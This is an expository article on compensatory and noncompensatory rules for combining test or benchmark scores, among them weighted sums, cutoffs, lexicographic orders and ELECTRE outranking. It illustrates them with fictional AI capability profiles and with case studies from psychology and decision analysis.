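# Compensatory and noncompensatory rules for combining scores, and their use in judging AI capability

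## Ability profiles and the rules that combine them

When a person takes several tests, or a laboratory runs an AI system through several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the resulting list of scores is called a *profile*. Most people who use a profile need to reduce it to a single result. An employer with one post to fill has to choose one applicant, for example, and a licensing board has to pass or fail each candidate. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into a single score, rank or pass/fail verdict.

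Some of these rules are *compensatory*, meaning that a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another, as in an ordinary average. Others are *noncompensatory*, meaning that high scores on other abilities cannot make up for certain low scores. For example, the British driving test begins with an eyesight check, and a candidate who cannot read a number plate fails however well they drive.

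Psychologists have long studied noncompensatory rules. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) traces the two best-known, "adequate on everything" and "adequate on anything", to H. M. Johnson in 1935. Clyde Coombs had written about them by 1951, and Robyn Dawes, his former student and co-author (Tversky, *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, 1992), worked on them in the 1960s. Decision analysts faced the same choice of rules when they compared weapon systems or building projects, and MacCrimmon surveyed their methods for the RAND Corporation in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives* (1968). Examining bodies have always had to decide in practice whether a good mark on one paper excuses a bad mark on another.

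### Three systems and four abilities

The table shows scores from 0 to 100 on four abilities for three fictional AI systems, P, Q and R. In this example, a 60 on memory means the same as a 60 on knowledge, which real tests seldom guarantee.

| System | Knowledge | Reasoning | Memory | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 90 | 20 | 75 |
| Q | 65 | 65 | 60 | 62 |
| R | 100 | 40 | 45 | 55 |

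Decision analysts start from this kind of table whatever they are comparing. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials from the Department for Communities and Local Government, calls it a performance matrix.

Sometimes two systems in the table can be compared without any rule. If one system scores at least as high as another on every ability, it *dominates* the other, and Roy and Bouyssou note in *Decision-aid* that this comparison holds whatever the values of the people involved. A fourth system with scores of 96, 91, 25 and 80 could not rank behind P under any rule in this section. None of P, Q and R dominates another, because each scores higher than each of the others on at least one ability, so calling one of them best requires a judgment about which differences count.

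Roy and Bouyssou set out three ways to argue such a case, and all three apply to P and Q. By majority, P is at least as good as Q because it scores higher on three of the four abilities. The second is a *veto*, the objection that P trails by 40 points on memory and that a gap so large blocks the claim however many other abilities P leads on. The third is to add up the differences. P leads by 30, 25 and 13 points, 68 in all, which is more than the 40 by which it trails on memory. This sum works only if a point of knowledge is worth as much as a point of memory, and nothing in the table shows that it is.

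Each of the three arguments is sound given its assumptions, and its arithmetic is correct, so the disagreement is about the purpose of the verdict. The British manual warns that scores and weights depend on a judgement about whose preferences they represent. It treats the final choice as a separate step after the analysis because no technique can account for every consideration relevant to a decision.

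### The basic rules

Write *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ for a system's scores on *n* abilities.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the products: *V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, with positive weights that add up to 1. When all the weights are equal, *V* is the mean, and P ranks first with 70, ahead of Q with 63 and R with 60. The ratio of two weights determines how much of a gain in one score makes up for a loss in the other. If knowledge has twice the weight of memory, a one-point gain in knowledge offsets a two-point loss in memory, whatever the level of either score. The choice of weights and the decision to add the scores both need separate justification.

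A *conjunctive rule* sets a cutoff *c*ᵢ for each ability and passes a system only if *x*ᵢ ≥ *c*ᵢ for every *i*. If every cutoff is 60, only Q passes. If every cutoff is 40, Q and R pass, but P fails despite having the best average. When all abilities share one cutoff, the highest cutoff a system can pass is its lowest score. Taking the minimum therefore turns the conjunctive rule into a numerical score, which is 60 for Q, 40 for R and 20 for P.

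A *disjunctive rule* passes a system if *x*ᵢ ≥ *c*ᵢ for at least one *i*. With every cutoff at 90, P and R pass and Q fails. The corresponding summary score is the maximum, which ranks R first with 100, then P with 95 and Q with 65.

Einhorn, who in 1970 proposed formulas that approximate the conjunctive and disjunctive rules, calls both noncompensatory, and most of the literature follows him. The term can be confusing for the disjunctive rule, because one high enough score makes up for any number of low ones. The rule is noncompensatory in the sense that scores below the cutoff cannot combine to produce a pass. If the cutoff is 70, a profile with four scores of 69 fails, while a profile with one 70 and three zeros passes.

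A *lexicographic rule* ranks systems by their scores on the most important ability and uses each later ability, in order of importance, only to break ties on the earlier ones. A dictionary orders words the same way, letter by letter. If memory comes first, Q ranks highest. If knowledge comes first, R ranks highest because it leads P by five points on knowledge, and its 50-point deficit on reasoning has no effect.

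A *counting rule* passes a system if at least *t* of its *n* scores reach their cutoffs. Kohli and Jedidi call this subset conjunction and note that it becomes the disjunctive rule when *t* = 1 and the conjunctive rule when *t* = *n*. P has three scores that reach a cutoff of 60, Q has four and R has one. At a cutoff of 70, P still has three but Q has none, because all of Q's scores lie between 60 and 65.

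| Basis of comparison | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 63 | 60 | P |
| Minimum | 20 | 60 | 40 | Q |
| Maximum | 95 | 65 | 100 | R |
| Scores of at least 60 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Q |
| Scores of at least 70 | 3 | 0 | 1 | P |
| Memory first | 20 | 60 | 45 | Q |
| Knowledge first | 95 | 65 | 100 | R |

Kohli and Jedidi also describe two things people can do when a conjunctive rule leaves them with too few acceptable options. They can lower the cutoffs, or they can lower the number of criteria an option must meet. These changes can admit different systems. Suppose a buyer demands at least 70 on all four abilities, and no system qualifies. P qualifies if the buyer accepts 70 on any three of the four, and Q qualifies if the buyer instead lowers the cutoff to 60 on all four.

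The word "importance" is similarly ambiguous. A buyer who says that memory matters most might mean that it should have the largest weight, say 30 per cent, with the remaining 70 per cent split evenly among the other abilities. P then still wins, with 66.7 against 62.8 for Q. The buyer might instead mean that memory comes first in a priority order, in which case P is last. In a majority vote among abilities, a large weight would mean extra votes and would not determine how many points of one ability make up for a point of another. Roy and Bouyssou conclude that a criterion's importance has a definite meaning only within a particular procedure.

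Roy and Slowinski (2013), in *Questions guiding the choice of a multicriteria decision aiding method*, offer a test for whether a rule permits compensation. It compares two options that are equal except on one criterion, where the second is significantly worse. The rule permits compensation if improvements on the other criteria could make the second option as good as the first. For example, if a copy of Q scores 20 on memory instead of 60, then under the mean, 40 extra points spread over the other three abilities make up for the loss. Under the minimum, no gain on the other abilities is enough, because the copy's lowest score stays at 20. Under a lexicographic rule, no gain is enough if memory comes first, but one extra point of knowledge outweighs the loss if knowledge comes first.

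They then applied the question to twelve decisions, most of them real cases that one of them had worked on, including the siting of a nuclear power plant, the extension of Paris metro lines and the assessment of credit applications. They judged it conceivable that good performances could make up for a very bad one in only three of the twelve (the nuclear plant, the design of a chemical reactor and one part of a rural water-supply project). This is some evidence, though not strong, that people who have to live with a decision often refuse to accept such trade-offs. The two analysts picked the cases and made the judgements themselves, they do not claim that the list is representative, and Roy invented a well-known family of methods that restrict compensation.

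### Scores, rankings and pass/fail decisions

Aggregation rules also differ in what they produce. *Scoring* gives each system a number, *ranking* puts the systems in order, and *classifying* assigns each system to a category fixed in advance, most simply pass or fail. Roy and Bouyssou compare classification to an ordinary examination, which every candidate can pass, and ranking to a competitive one, where a candidate's place depends on the other candidates.

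A score contains more information than a ranking or a pass/fail result. Anyone who has the three means can rank the systems or apply a cutoff to them. Only P passes at 65, and all three pass at 60. The ranking P, Q, R does not show that P leads Q by seven points and Q leads R by three, or whether any of the three is good enough. None of them passes a conjunctive cutoff of 70.

According to Roy and Slowinski, any method that assigns each option a number needs an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal differences. Taking the minimum can work with a weaker scale, as long as a 60 on one ability is comparable with a 60 on another. Lexicographic and conjunctive rules need only an order within each ability, plus a cutoff for each in the conjunctive case. So if the scores are too rough to add, a noncompensatory rule can be a sensible choice even for someone who does not object to compensation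 in principle.

Reasonable comparisons between pairs of systems may not produce a ranking. Say that one system counts as at least as good as another if it matches or beats it on at least three of the four abilities. Then P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R. But P beats R on only two abilities, and R beats P on the other two, so neither counts as at least as good as the other, and the rule does not rank the three systems. Roy and Bouyssou accept such gaps in exchange for a method that asserts only the preferences the evidence supports, but the gaps are a serious drawback for a user who needs a complete order.

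Ranking makes sense when all the options are available at once, as when the Paris transport authority had twelve metro extensions to compare. A bank cannot wait until it has seen every loan application, so it sorts each one into a category as it arrives. Adding a new option also doesn't change how earlier ones were classified. If a fourth system scores 98 on every ability, Q drops in the ranking but still meets the cutoff of 60 on all four abilities.

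### Even and uneven profiles

If scores on different abilities rise and fall together, the choice of rule makes little difference. A system with about 80 on everything beats a system with about 60 on everything under any of the rules above. The rules can rank two systems differently only if at least one system scores much higher on some abilities than on others.

Kohli and Jedidi found this in medical data from 569 patients with a breast lump, 212 of whom had a malignant tumour. The data covered seven characteristics of the cells that doctors had drawn from each lump. Their counting rule classes a tumour as malignant if at least *t* of the seven characteristics are suspicious. They fitted a probabilistic version of it for every *t* from 1 to 7, and *t* = 2 fitted best. A logistic regression, a standard compensatory model that adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a probability,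 fitted about equally well. Its log-likelihood (a measure of fit, better when closer to zero) was −83.84, against −84.38 for the counting rule.

The two models nevertheless disagree sharply about patients whose cells look reassuring on two of the most informative characteristics and worrying on all the others. The regression puts the probability of malignancy at 0.0016. Kohli and Jedidi put it above 0.61 under the counting rule, a figure they reach by adding two probabilities. The independence assumption in their own model would give about 0.54, which is still far above the regression's figure. Cancer tends to alter several features of a cell at once, and no patient in the sample had this profile, so the data could not show which model was right.

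Human test scores resemble the cancer data in that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI systems' results are often much less even. Many systems have a *jagged profile*, meaning they excel at tasks that people find hard and fail at tasks that people find easy. P's profile is mildly jagged, and P ranks first of the three systems by mean score and last by minimum score.

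## Weighted sums

Raw scores have to be converted to a common scale before an analyst can weight and add them. The choice of conversion can change a ranking just as easily as the choice of weights, though people who dispute a weighted sum usually dispute the weights.

When the three fictional systems were scored from 0 to 100 on every ability, with equal weights, P led Q by 70 to 63. If the memory test had been marked out of 200 instead, the systems would remember exactly as much as before, but P's memory score would be 40, Q's 120 and R's 90. The means would then be 75 for P, 78 for Q and about 71 for R, so Q would rank first.

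### Choosing a common scale

An analyst can avoid this by converting every score to the same scale before adding. *Evaluation and Decision Models*, by Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, describes two ways to do so. Dividing each score by the highest score on that criterion preserves ratios, so an option that scored twice as high as another still does. Subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range gives the best option 1 and the worst 0, and preserves ratios between differences.

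Either conversion affects how much a point on one scale counts relative to a point on the other. Perception scores for P, Q and R run from 55 to 75, and reasoning scores run from 40 to 90. If an analyst converts both ranges to 0–1 and gives them equal weights, a point of perception adds a twentieth to the total and a point of reasoning adds a fiftieth. One point of perception then makes up for two and a half points of reasoning, which the analyst may not have intended.

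Both conversions also depend on which options are in the comparison. Bouyssou and colleagues illustrate this with a Belgian student they call Thierry, who in 1993 compared 14 four-year-old cars on cost, acceleration, pick-up in traffic, brakes and road-holding. They chose weights that seemed to fit his tastes and divided each figure by the highest in the group. A Nissan Sunny came out just ahead of a Peugeot 309, the car Thierry had actually picked. When they repeated the calculation with the same weights on only the four cars he had shortlisted, the Peugeot came out just ahead of the Nissan. Removing the ten cars Thierry had rejected had changed the highest figures, and so the divisors. The margin was tiny both times, so the two cars are best treated as tied. Fixed reference points, such as the worst performance the buyer would accept, would prevent the reversal, but the buyer then has to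 choose them.

### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio of two weights is the number of points of one ability that make up for a point of the other. On the original 0–100 scales, P's leads over Q add up to 68 points, and P trails by 40 on memory. If the other three abilities share one weight, Q overtakes P once a point of memory is worth more than 68/40, or 1.7, points of the others. Marking memory out of 200 made each original point worth 2, which put Q ahead.

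A weight depends on the units of its criterion. If Thierry recorded acceleration times in minutes instead of seconds, he would have to multiply the weight on acceleration by 60 to express the same preferences. Asking someone how important memory is, without giving a range of scores, therefore cannot produce a usable weight. Decision analysts instead use *swing weighting*, in which they ask the buyer to compare improvements from the worst level to the best on each criterion. For the three systems, the buyer would compare a rise in memory from 20 to 60 with a rise in knowledge from 65 to 100.

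A weighted sum also holds the exchange rate constant over the whole scale, but the rate people would accept often changes along it. Thierry cared a lot about getting close to 28 seconds over a standing kilometre and had little interest in cars slower than 29. Bouyssou and colleagues invent an interview to show how an analyst could measure such preferences. The analyst asks what improvement in acceleration would exactly justify paying €17,500 instead of €16,500. Thierry answers 29.2 seconds for a car that takes 29.5, and 28.9 for one that takes 29.2. After that he will pay €1,000 for an improvement of only 0.2 seconds, from 28.9 to 28.7, then to 28.5 and so on. Each step is worth the same to him, so the analyst can use the steps as units of value.

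Plotting these steps gives a *value function*, which converts raw scores on one criterion into units of value. The *additive value model* applies such a function to each criterion and adds the results:

*V* = *v*₁(*x*₁) + … + *v*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The functions now include the weights, and the weighted sum is the special case in which every function is a straight line. Curved functions can change which system wins. If a buyer considers a system with a memory score of 20 almost unusable, the rise from 20 to 60 might be worth more than the 68 points by which P leads elsewhere, and Q would win. The model is still compensatory, because a large enough lead on the other abilities would put P back in front.

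### When adding is legitimate

An additive total can represent someone's preferences only if the criteria do not interact in those preferences, a condition called *preferential independence*. If two options have the same scores on some criteria, the person's preference between them must stay the same when those shared scores change to any other shared scores.

Bouyssou and colleagues give the familiar example of wine. Many people prefer white wine to red with fish, and red to white with meat. No additive model can represent these preferences. If fish with white wine has a higher total than fish with red, white wine must have a higher value than red, because the value of fish is the same in both totals. The model then has to rank white wine above red with meat as well.

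Attributes can satisfy the condition even if they are statistically correlated. Cars that accelerate well also tend to have good pick-up in traffic, but a buyer who cares about both can consistently add their scores.

The minimum also violates preferential independence. If two systems both score 20 on memory, and one scores 95 on everything else while the other scores 65, they tie at 20 under the minimum. If both memory scores rise to 100, the first system gets 95 and the second gets 65. An additive model would put the first system ahead in both cases, so no choice of weights or value functions reproduces the minimum exactly. The product of positive scores, which ranks options in the same order as the geometric mean (one of the power means), satisfies preferential independence because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum.

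Gérard Debreu in 1960, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, worked out when an additive model exists, in what became the theory of conjoint measurement. They started with only an ordering of combinations, such as a buyer's ranking of pairs of knowledge and memory levels, and asked when numbers can be assigned to the levels so that their sums reproduce the ordering. With two abilities, an additive model requires more than preferential independence. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be levels of knowledge and *x*, *y* and *z* levels of memory. Under an additive model, a buyer who prefers (*a*, *y*) to (*b*, *x*) and (*b*, *z*) to (*c*, *y*) must also prefer (*a*, *z*) to (*c*, *x*), because the values of *b* and *y* cancel when the two inequalities are added. With three or more abilities, preferential independence for every group of abilities is enough, apart from some technical conditions. Ralph Keeney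 and Howard Raiffa made this result a standard tool of decision analysis in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

### Why the choice of weights often matters little

The choice of weights often has surprisingly little effect on the result. The mathematics goes back to Wilks, in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) found that virtually any weights give the same prediction if there are enough predictors, they correlate positively with one another, and each points in the right direction.

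The reason is easiest to see with scores that have the same mean and spread. Suppose Ann's formula gives double weight to half of the abilities, and Bob's gives double weight to the other half. If the abilities are uncorrelated, the two totals correlate at 0.80, however many abilities there are. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, the totals correlate at 0.93 with two abilities and 0.98 with ten. Positively correlated scores have a common dimension, the *general factor*, to which every ability contributes. Adding abilities increases its share of both totals, while the parts specific to each ability tend to average out, so Ann's and Bob's totals both measure mostly the general factor.

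Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested how far this holds in practice in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974). *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports their results. They standardised the scores, since adding raw examination scores to grade averages would be meaningless. For each data set they then generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight to match the expected direction. They compared these formulas with equal weights, with human judges and with regression, which estimates the best weights from data. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

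| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students | .33 and .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value assigned to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | not reported | .97 |

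Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every comparison, although the .19 for faculty ratings is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the students. They also predicted better than regression on new cases for both grades and faculty ratings. Regression fits its weights partly to accidents of the sample, and Dawes estimates that it needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before it does better than equal weights. In the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors, regression explained about 21 per cent of the variance, against 12 per cent for equal weights, so weights can matter when there is enough data to estimate them.

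The ellipses show that a sum can work well even when the true formula is not additive. The experimenters had computed each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. A plain sum of the three features still correlated at .97 with the true value, because a higher score on any feature always meant a higher value.

Wainer calculated how much explained variance is lost on average by using equal weights. Suppose that *k* standardised, uncorrelated predictors have true weights uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and someone uses 0.5 for all of them. The error in each weight reduces the explained variance by the square of that error, which averages 1/48, so the expected loss is *k*/48. (Wainer prints *k*/96 because his integral leaves out the density of the uniform distribution.) With two predictors, the true weights explain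 about 54 per cent of the variance on average, and equal weights explain about 50 per cent.

That is a small loss, but Wainer's assumptions rule out predictors that contribute almost nothing, and he advises discarding those beforehand. Equal weights therefore work after somebody has chosen the variables well. Dawes and Corrigan likewise concluded that the skill lies in knowing which variables to look at. These results also concern prediction across a whole group, and two totals that correlate at 0.93 can still rank a particular pair of uneven profiles differently.

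### Conflicting criteria

The choice of weights matters more when the scores are negatively correlated. Dawes notes that *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at .80 when *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, and warns that the general result holds as long as the correlations are not negative. For standardised scores with correlation *r*, the correlation between the two totals is (4 + 5*r*)/(5 + 4*r*). It falls to 0.50 at *r* = −0.5 and to zero at *r* = −0.8. When *r* is below −0.8, options that do well under one set of weights tend to do badly under the other.

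The criteria in purchases and policy choices often conflict. Cheap cars tend to be slow, for example, so a car that scores well for its low price usually scores poorly on performance. Options that are worse on every criterion drop out early, which sharpens the conflict among the rest.

Dawes describes a case from Denver, where the police wanted bullets that were better at stopping an attacker and civil liberties groups objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping effectiveness, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The two risk ratings were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave harm about two-thirds of the total weight and stopping effectiveness one-third. All but eight bullets were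 worse than some other bullet on both effectiveness and harm. Any weighting would have picked one of those eight, but which one depended on the weights. The city council accepted the winner, probably in part because it was both more effective and less harmful than the existing bullet.

### Five methods on six water projects

The choice of method may also matter less than people expect. Hajkowicz and Higgins (2008), in *A comparison of multiple criteria analysis techniques for water resource management*, applied five methods to six published decisions, including water supply for the Iranian city of Zahidan and irrigation in Thailand. For each decision, they compared the rankings the methods produced from the same scores and stated weights. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and all five methods put the same option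 first in every decision. Hajkowicz and Higgins conclude that analysts should worry less about the method and more about choosing the criteria, options and weights.

Some of that agreement is built into the methods. The five included the weighted sum and PROMETHEE II, an outranking method that compares options in pairs. The version they used averages the differences between an option's weighted sum and those of its rivals, so it has to produce the same order as the weighted sum. Compromise programming, which ranks options by their distance from the best scores, also reduces to a weighted sum when its exponent is 1. In the three decisions where any methods disagreed, PROMETHEE II and compromise programming both matched the weighted sum perfectly.

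The range-of-value method keeps the additive model but uses only the order of the weights. Comparing it with the weighted sum is therefore a small test of how much the size of the weights matters, and the rank correlations in those three decisions were 0.90, 0.75 and 0.92. On criteria that have only an order, such as "poor, fair, good", the fifth method, Evamix, records only which option is ahead instead of adding scores. For Zahidan, where the data mixed ordered categories with measured quantities, Evamix's ranking correlated at only 0.52 with the weighted sum and 0.29 with the range-of-value method.

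## Cutoffs, priority orders and vetoes

Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, studied rules that treat every criterion as Evamix treats ordered categories, so that the size of a lead never matters. Let *W*(*x*, *y*) be the set of criteria on which option *x* beats option *y*, meaning that *x*'s level is the better one when everything else is equal. Preferences are noncompensatory in his sense if, for any four options *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, the following holds:

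If *x* beats *y* on exactly the criteria where *z* beats *w*, and *y* beats *x* on exactly the criteria where *w* beats *z*, then *x* is preferred to *y* exactly when *z* is preferred to *w*.

For example, P beats Q on knowledge, reasoning and perception, and Q beats P on memory. A buyer who prefers P to Q under such a rule must also prefer a system that scores 66 on knowledge, 66 on reasoning, 0 on memory and 63 on perception to one that scores 65, 65, 100 and 62, because the first system also wins on everything except memory.

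This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of "noncompensatory", and it excludes both the minimum and the conjunctive rule. Suppose P's memory score rises to 58 and Q's knowledge score falls to 50. Each system still wins on the same abilities, but the higher minimum is now P's (58 against 50) rather than Q's. With a cutoff of 55 on every ability, P now passes and Q fails, the reverse of the original result. Cutoffs stop a surplus from making up for a shortfall, but they still depend on the size of the scores.

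### Why ignoring the size of wins leads to a priority order

Fishburn's definition allows knowledge to outweigh reasoning and memory separately but be outweighed by the two together. It also allows preferences to form a cycle, in which case an option can lose to a rival that it beats on every criterion.

Most of this freedom disappears if the preferences have to form a ranking, with ties allowed. Fishburn proved that the rule must then be lexicographic if every criterion has at least three levels, each better than the next.

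Suppose a buyer considers knowledge and memory equally important and ignores the size of wins. System A scores 60 on knowledge and 90 on memory, B scores 90 and 30, and C scores 30 and 60. A ties with B, and B ties with C, because each system in the pair wins on one ability. In a ranking, A would then have to tie with C, but A beats C on both abilities. To rank the systems while ignoring the size of wins, the buyer therefore has to give one ability priority over the other.

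Suppose knowledge outweighs reasoning and memory individually. System D scores 90 on knowledge, 60 on reasoning and 60 on memory. In the same order, E scores 60, 90 and 60, and F scores 30, 90 and 90. D beats E because knowledge outweighs reasoning, and E beats F because knowledge outweighs memory. A ranking must then also place D above F, although F scores higher on both reasoning and memory. So knowledge outweighs the other two combined.

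### Selecting people with cutoffs

*Social Selection Based on Multidimensional Criteria* (Dawes, 1964) examines the conjunctive and disjunctive rules as ways of choosing people. The two rules can admit very different numbers from the same pool. If half the applicants reach the cutoff on each of four unrelated abilities, a conjunctive rule admits one applicant in 16 and a disjunctive rule admits 15 in 16. If the four abilities are perfectly correlated, both rules admit half.

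An employer who wants to admit half the applicants therefore needs different cutoffs under each rule. With four unrelated abilities, the conjunctive cutoffs must be low enough that about 84 per cent of applicants reach each one, and the disjunctive cutoffs high enough that only about 16 per cent do. The conjunctive rule screens out people with a serious weakness, and the disjunctive rule picks people with an outstanding strength. The choice between them depends on whether a serious weakness in any ability would hurt performance in the job, or whether one outstanding strength is enough to do it well.

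### Priority orders with a margin

For whole-number scores from 0 to 100, a lexicographic order gives the same ranking as a weighted sum in which each ability has 101 times the weight of the next. One extra point on an ability then outweighs a 100-point lead on every ability below it, and few people would trust a test enough to allow that.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who deals with this by adding a margin. The employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants differ by more than three IQ points, the employer picks the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. Tversky calls this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. It seems sensible, but it can fail with only three applicants:

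| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 120 | 6 |
| Ben | 123 | 4 |
| Cleo | 126 | 2 |

The employer prefers Ada to Ben and Ben to Cleo, because the IQ gap in each pair is only three points and the employer then chooses by experience. But Cleo's IQ is six points higher than Ada's, so the employer prefers Cleo to Ada. Preferences that run in a circle like this are *intransitive*. If the employer compares two applicants and then compares the winner with the third, the applicant considered last gets the job.

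The employer could avoid the circle by sorting IQs into fixed bands, such as 120–122 and 123–125, and using experience only to rank candidates within a band. This produces a proper ranking, but the one-point difference between 122 and 123 again outweighs any difference in experience.

Tversky tested whether people choose this way. In his first experiment, students chose between gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the chances only as sectors of a disc, so small differences were hard to judge. Eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates passed a preliminary screening for the pattern he was looking for, then made each choice 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had intransitive preferences, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One student picked the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles,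 but picked the better odds in 85 per cent of choices between the two extremes.

In Tversky's second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants, each described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told them that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He then gave the 15 students who passed a screening sets of applicants with scores spaced to fit the margin each student seemed to use. About 31 per cent of their choices among three applicants were intransitive, against 20 per cent expected if their underlying preferences were transitive and 30 per cent under the lexicographic semiorder. None of the students had noticed the intransitivity. When Tversky explained the rule to one of them, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

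Because of the screening, these figures do not show how common such preferences are, and later researchers have questioned whether the data show them at all. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) trace the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalyzed his data and argue that nobody has produced unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. In four studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that most people combine attributes, so that two differences too small to matter separately can together reverse a choice. Very few showed the predicted circles. The lexicographic semiorder therefore looks like a poor description of how most people choose, though an employer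 who adopted it as a written policy would still get the circle in the table.

Compensatory rules can produce circular preferences too. Tversky also analysed a model in which people compare two options one criterion at a time, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add up the results. He proved that with three or more criteria, the model guarantees transitive preferences only if the conversion is linear for every criterion. A buyer who gives large differences more than proportional weight can therefore have circular preferences even when using all the information. Majority votes across benchmarks can also rank language models in a circle.

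### Elimination by aspects

Many buyers narrow down a long list in stages. Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, modelled this by treating each option as a set of features, or *aspects*. At each stage the buyer chooses an aspect and eliminates every option that lacks it, until one option remains. The buyer chooses each aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its importance (Monash University, *Elimination-By-Aspects Model*). The order of the criteria can therefore change from one decision to the next, unlike in a lexicographic rule.

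Suppose a buyer choosing among P, Q and R considers three aspects: knowledge of at least 90 (P and R), reasoning of at least 60 (P and Q) and memory of at least 60 (only Q). If the buyer starts with memory, they choose Q. Starting with knowledge eliminates Q, and reasoning then eliminates R, leaving P. Starting with reasoning eliminates R, and the choice between P and Q depends on whether knowledge or memory comes next. If all three aspects are equally important, the buyer chooses P and Q half the time each. If memory is twice as important as each of the others, the buyer chooses Q two times out of three. The buyer never chooses R, because its perfect score on knowledge counts for no more than P's 95.

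Elimination by aspects is closer to compensatory models than it looks. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) derived it by assuming that the value of each aspect varies at random. They showed that one special case is the multinomial logit, a standard model of consumer choice that marketing researchers usually apply to weighted sums.

### Outranking and vetoes

In the mid-1960s the French consultancy SEMA ran into problems with weighted sums while advising firms on new activities, and called in Bernard Roy. He and his colleagues developed ELECTRE, a family of methods that compare options in pairs. In the simplest version, one option *outranks* another if it passes two tests.

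The first test measures *concordance*, the share of the total weight on criteria where the option is at least as good as its rival. This share has to reach a threshold. The second test checks for *discordance*, a lead for the rival on any single criterion that is large enough for a veto.

The table applies both tests to P, Q and R, with equal weights, a concordance threshold of 0.7 and a veto at a gap of 40 points.

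| Claim | Concordance | Largest gap against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is at least as good as Q | 0.75 | 40 (memory) | Veto |
| Q is at least as good as P | 0.25 | 30 (knowledge) | Too little support |
| Q is at least as good as R | 0.75 | 35 (knowledge) | Q outranks R |
| R is at least as good as Q | 0.25 | 25 (reasoning) | Too little support |
| P is at least as good as R | 0.50 | 25 (memory) | Too little support |
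| R is at least as good as P | 0.50 | 50 (reasoning) | Too little support |

P and Q are *incomparable*, meaning the evidence does not support the claim that either is at least as good as the other. In a tie, they would be equally good. If the analyst raises the veto threshold to 50, P outranks Q.

The analyst can also set an *indifference threshold* below which differences do not count. If a five-point gap falls below the threshold, P counts as equal to R on knowledge. P's concordance against R then rises to 0.75, and P outranks R.

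A later version, ELECTRE III, replaces the yes-or-no result with a degree of credibility between 0 and 1. Each criterion has a *preference threshold p*, the gap beyond which a difference clearly counts, and a veto threshold *v*. The discordance on a criterion is

*d* = (gap − *p*) / (*v* − *p*),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If *d* is greater than the concordance *c*, the analyst multiplies *c* by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *c*). For P against Q, let *p* be 20 points. With a veto threshold of 50, discordance on memory is 0.67, which is less than 0.75, so credibility stays at 0.75. With a veto threshold of 45, discordance is 0.8 and credibility falls to 0.6. At 40 it falls to zero.

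### Siting a nuclear power plant

*Comparison of two decision-aid models applied to a nuclear power plant siting* (Roy and Bouyssou, 1986) applies ELECTRE III to a decision that Keeney and Nair had already studied with a compensatory method. The Washington Public Power Supply System wanted to know which of nine possible sites deserved further study. Keeney and Nair gave each site a utility on six criteria (public health and safety, loss of salmon, other biological effects, socio-economic effects, the length of intrusive power lines, and cost) and combined these utilities into one number.

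Both methods ranked Site 3 first and Sites 5 and 6 near the bottom, but they ranked Site 1 very differently. Site 1 had very good results on four criteria and the worst of the nine sites on the other two, health and salmon. Keeney and Nair's model ranked it third, with a utility of 0.885 against 0.926 for Site 3. ELECTRE III put it in the bottom group, and Roy and Bouyssou recommended dropping it. Site 8, a compromise with no extreme results, ranked fifth in Keeney and Nair's model and just behind Site 3 in ELECTRE III.

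Roy and Bouyssou attribute the disagreement to differences in principle over how much compensation to allow and how far to treat small differences as real. Keeney and Nair, for example, counted every mile of power line as a real difference, while Roy and Bouyssou ignored differences of about a mile because they doubted that anyone could measure the intrusive stretches so exactly.

The scales probably affected the ranking too. The population index that measured the risk to health ran from 0.011 to 0.057 across the nine sites, but Keeney and Nair's scale extended to 0.2, so even the worst site had a utility of about 0.7 on health and lost little overall by coming last. Their formula for combining the criteria also gave a good result on one criterion less value when the results on the others were already good, which slightly favours uneven sites like Site 1. A utility model with a narrower scale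 or a different formula might have ranked Site 1 lower and still been compensatory.

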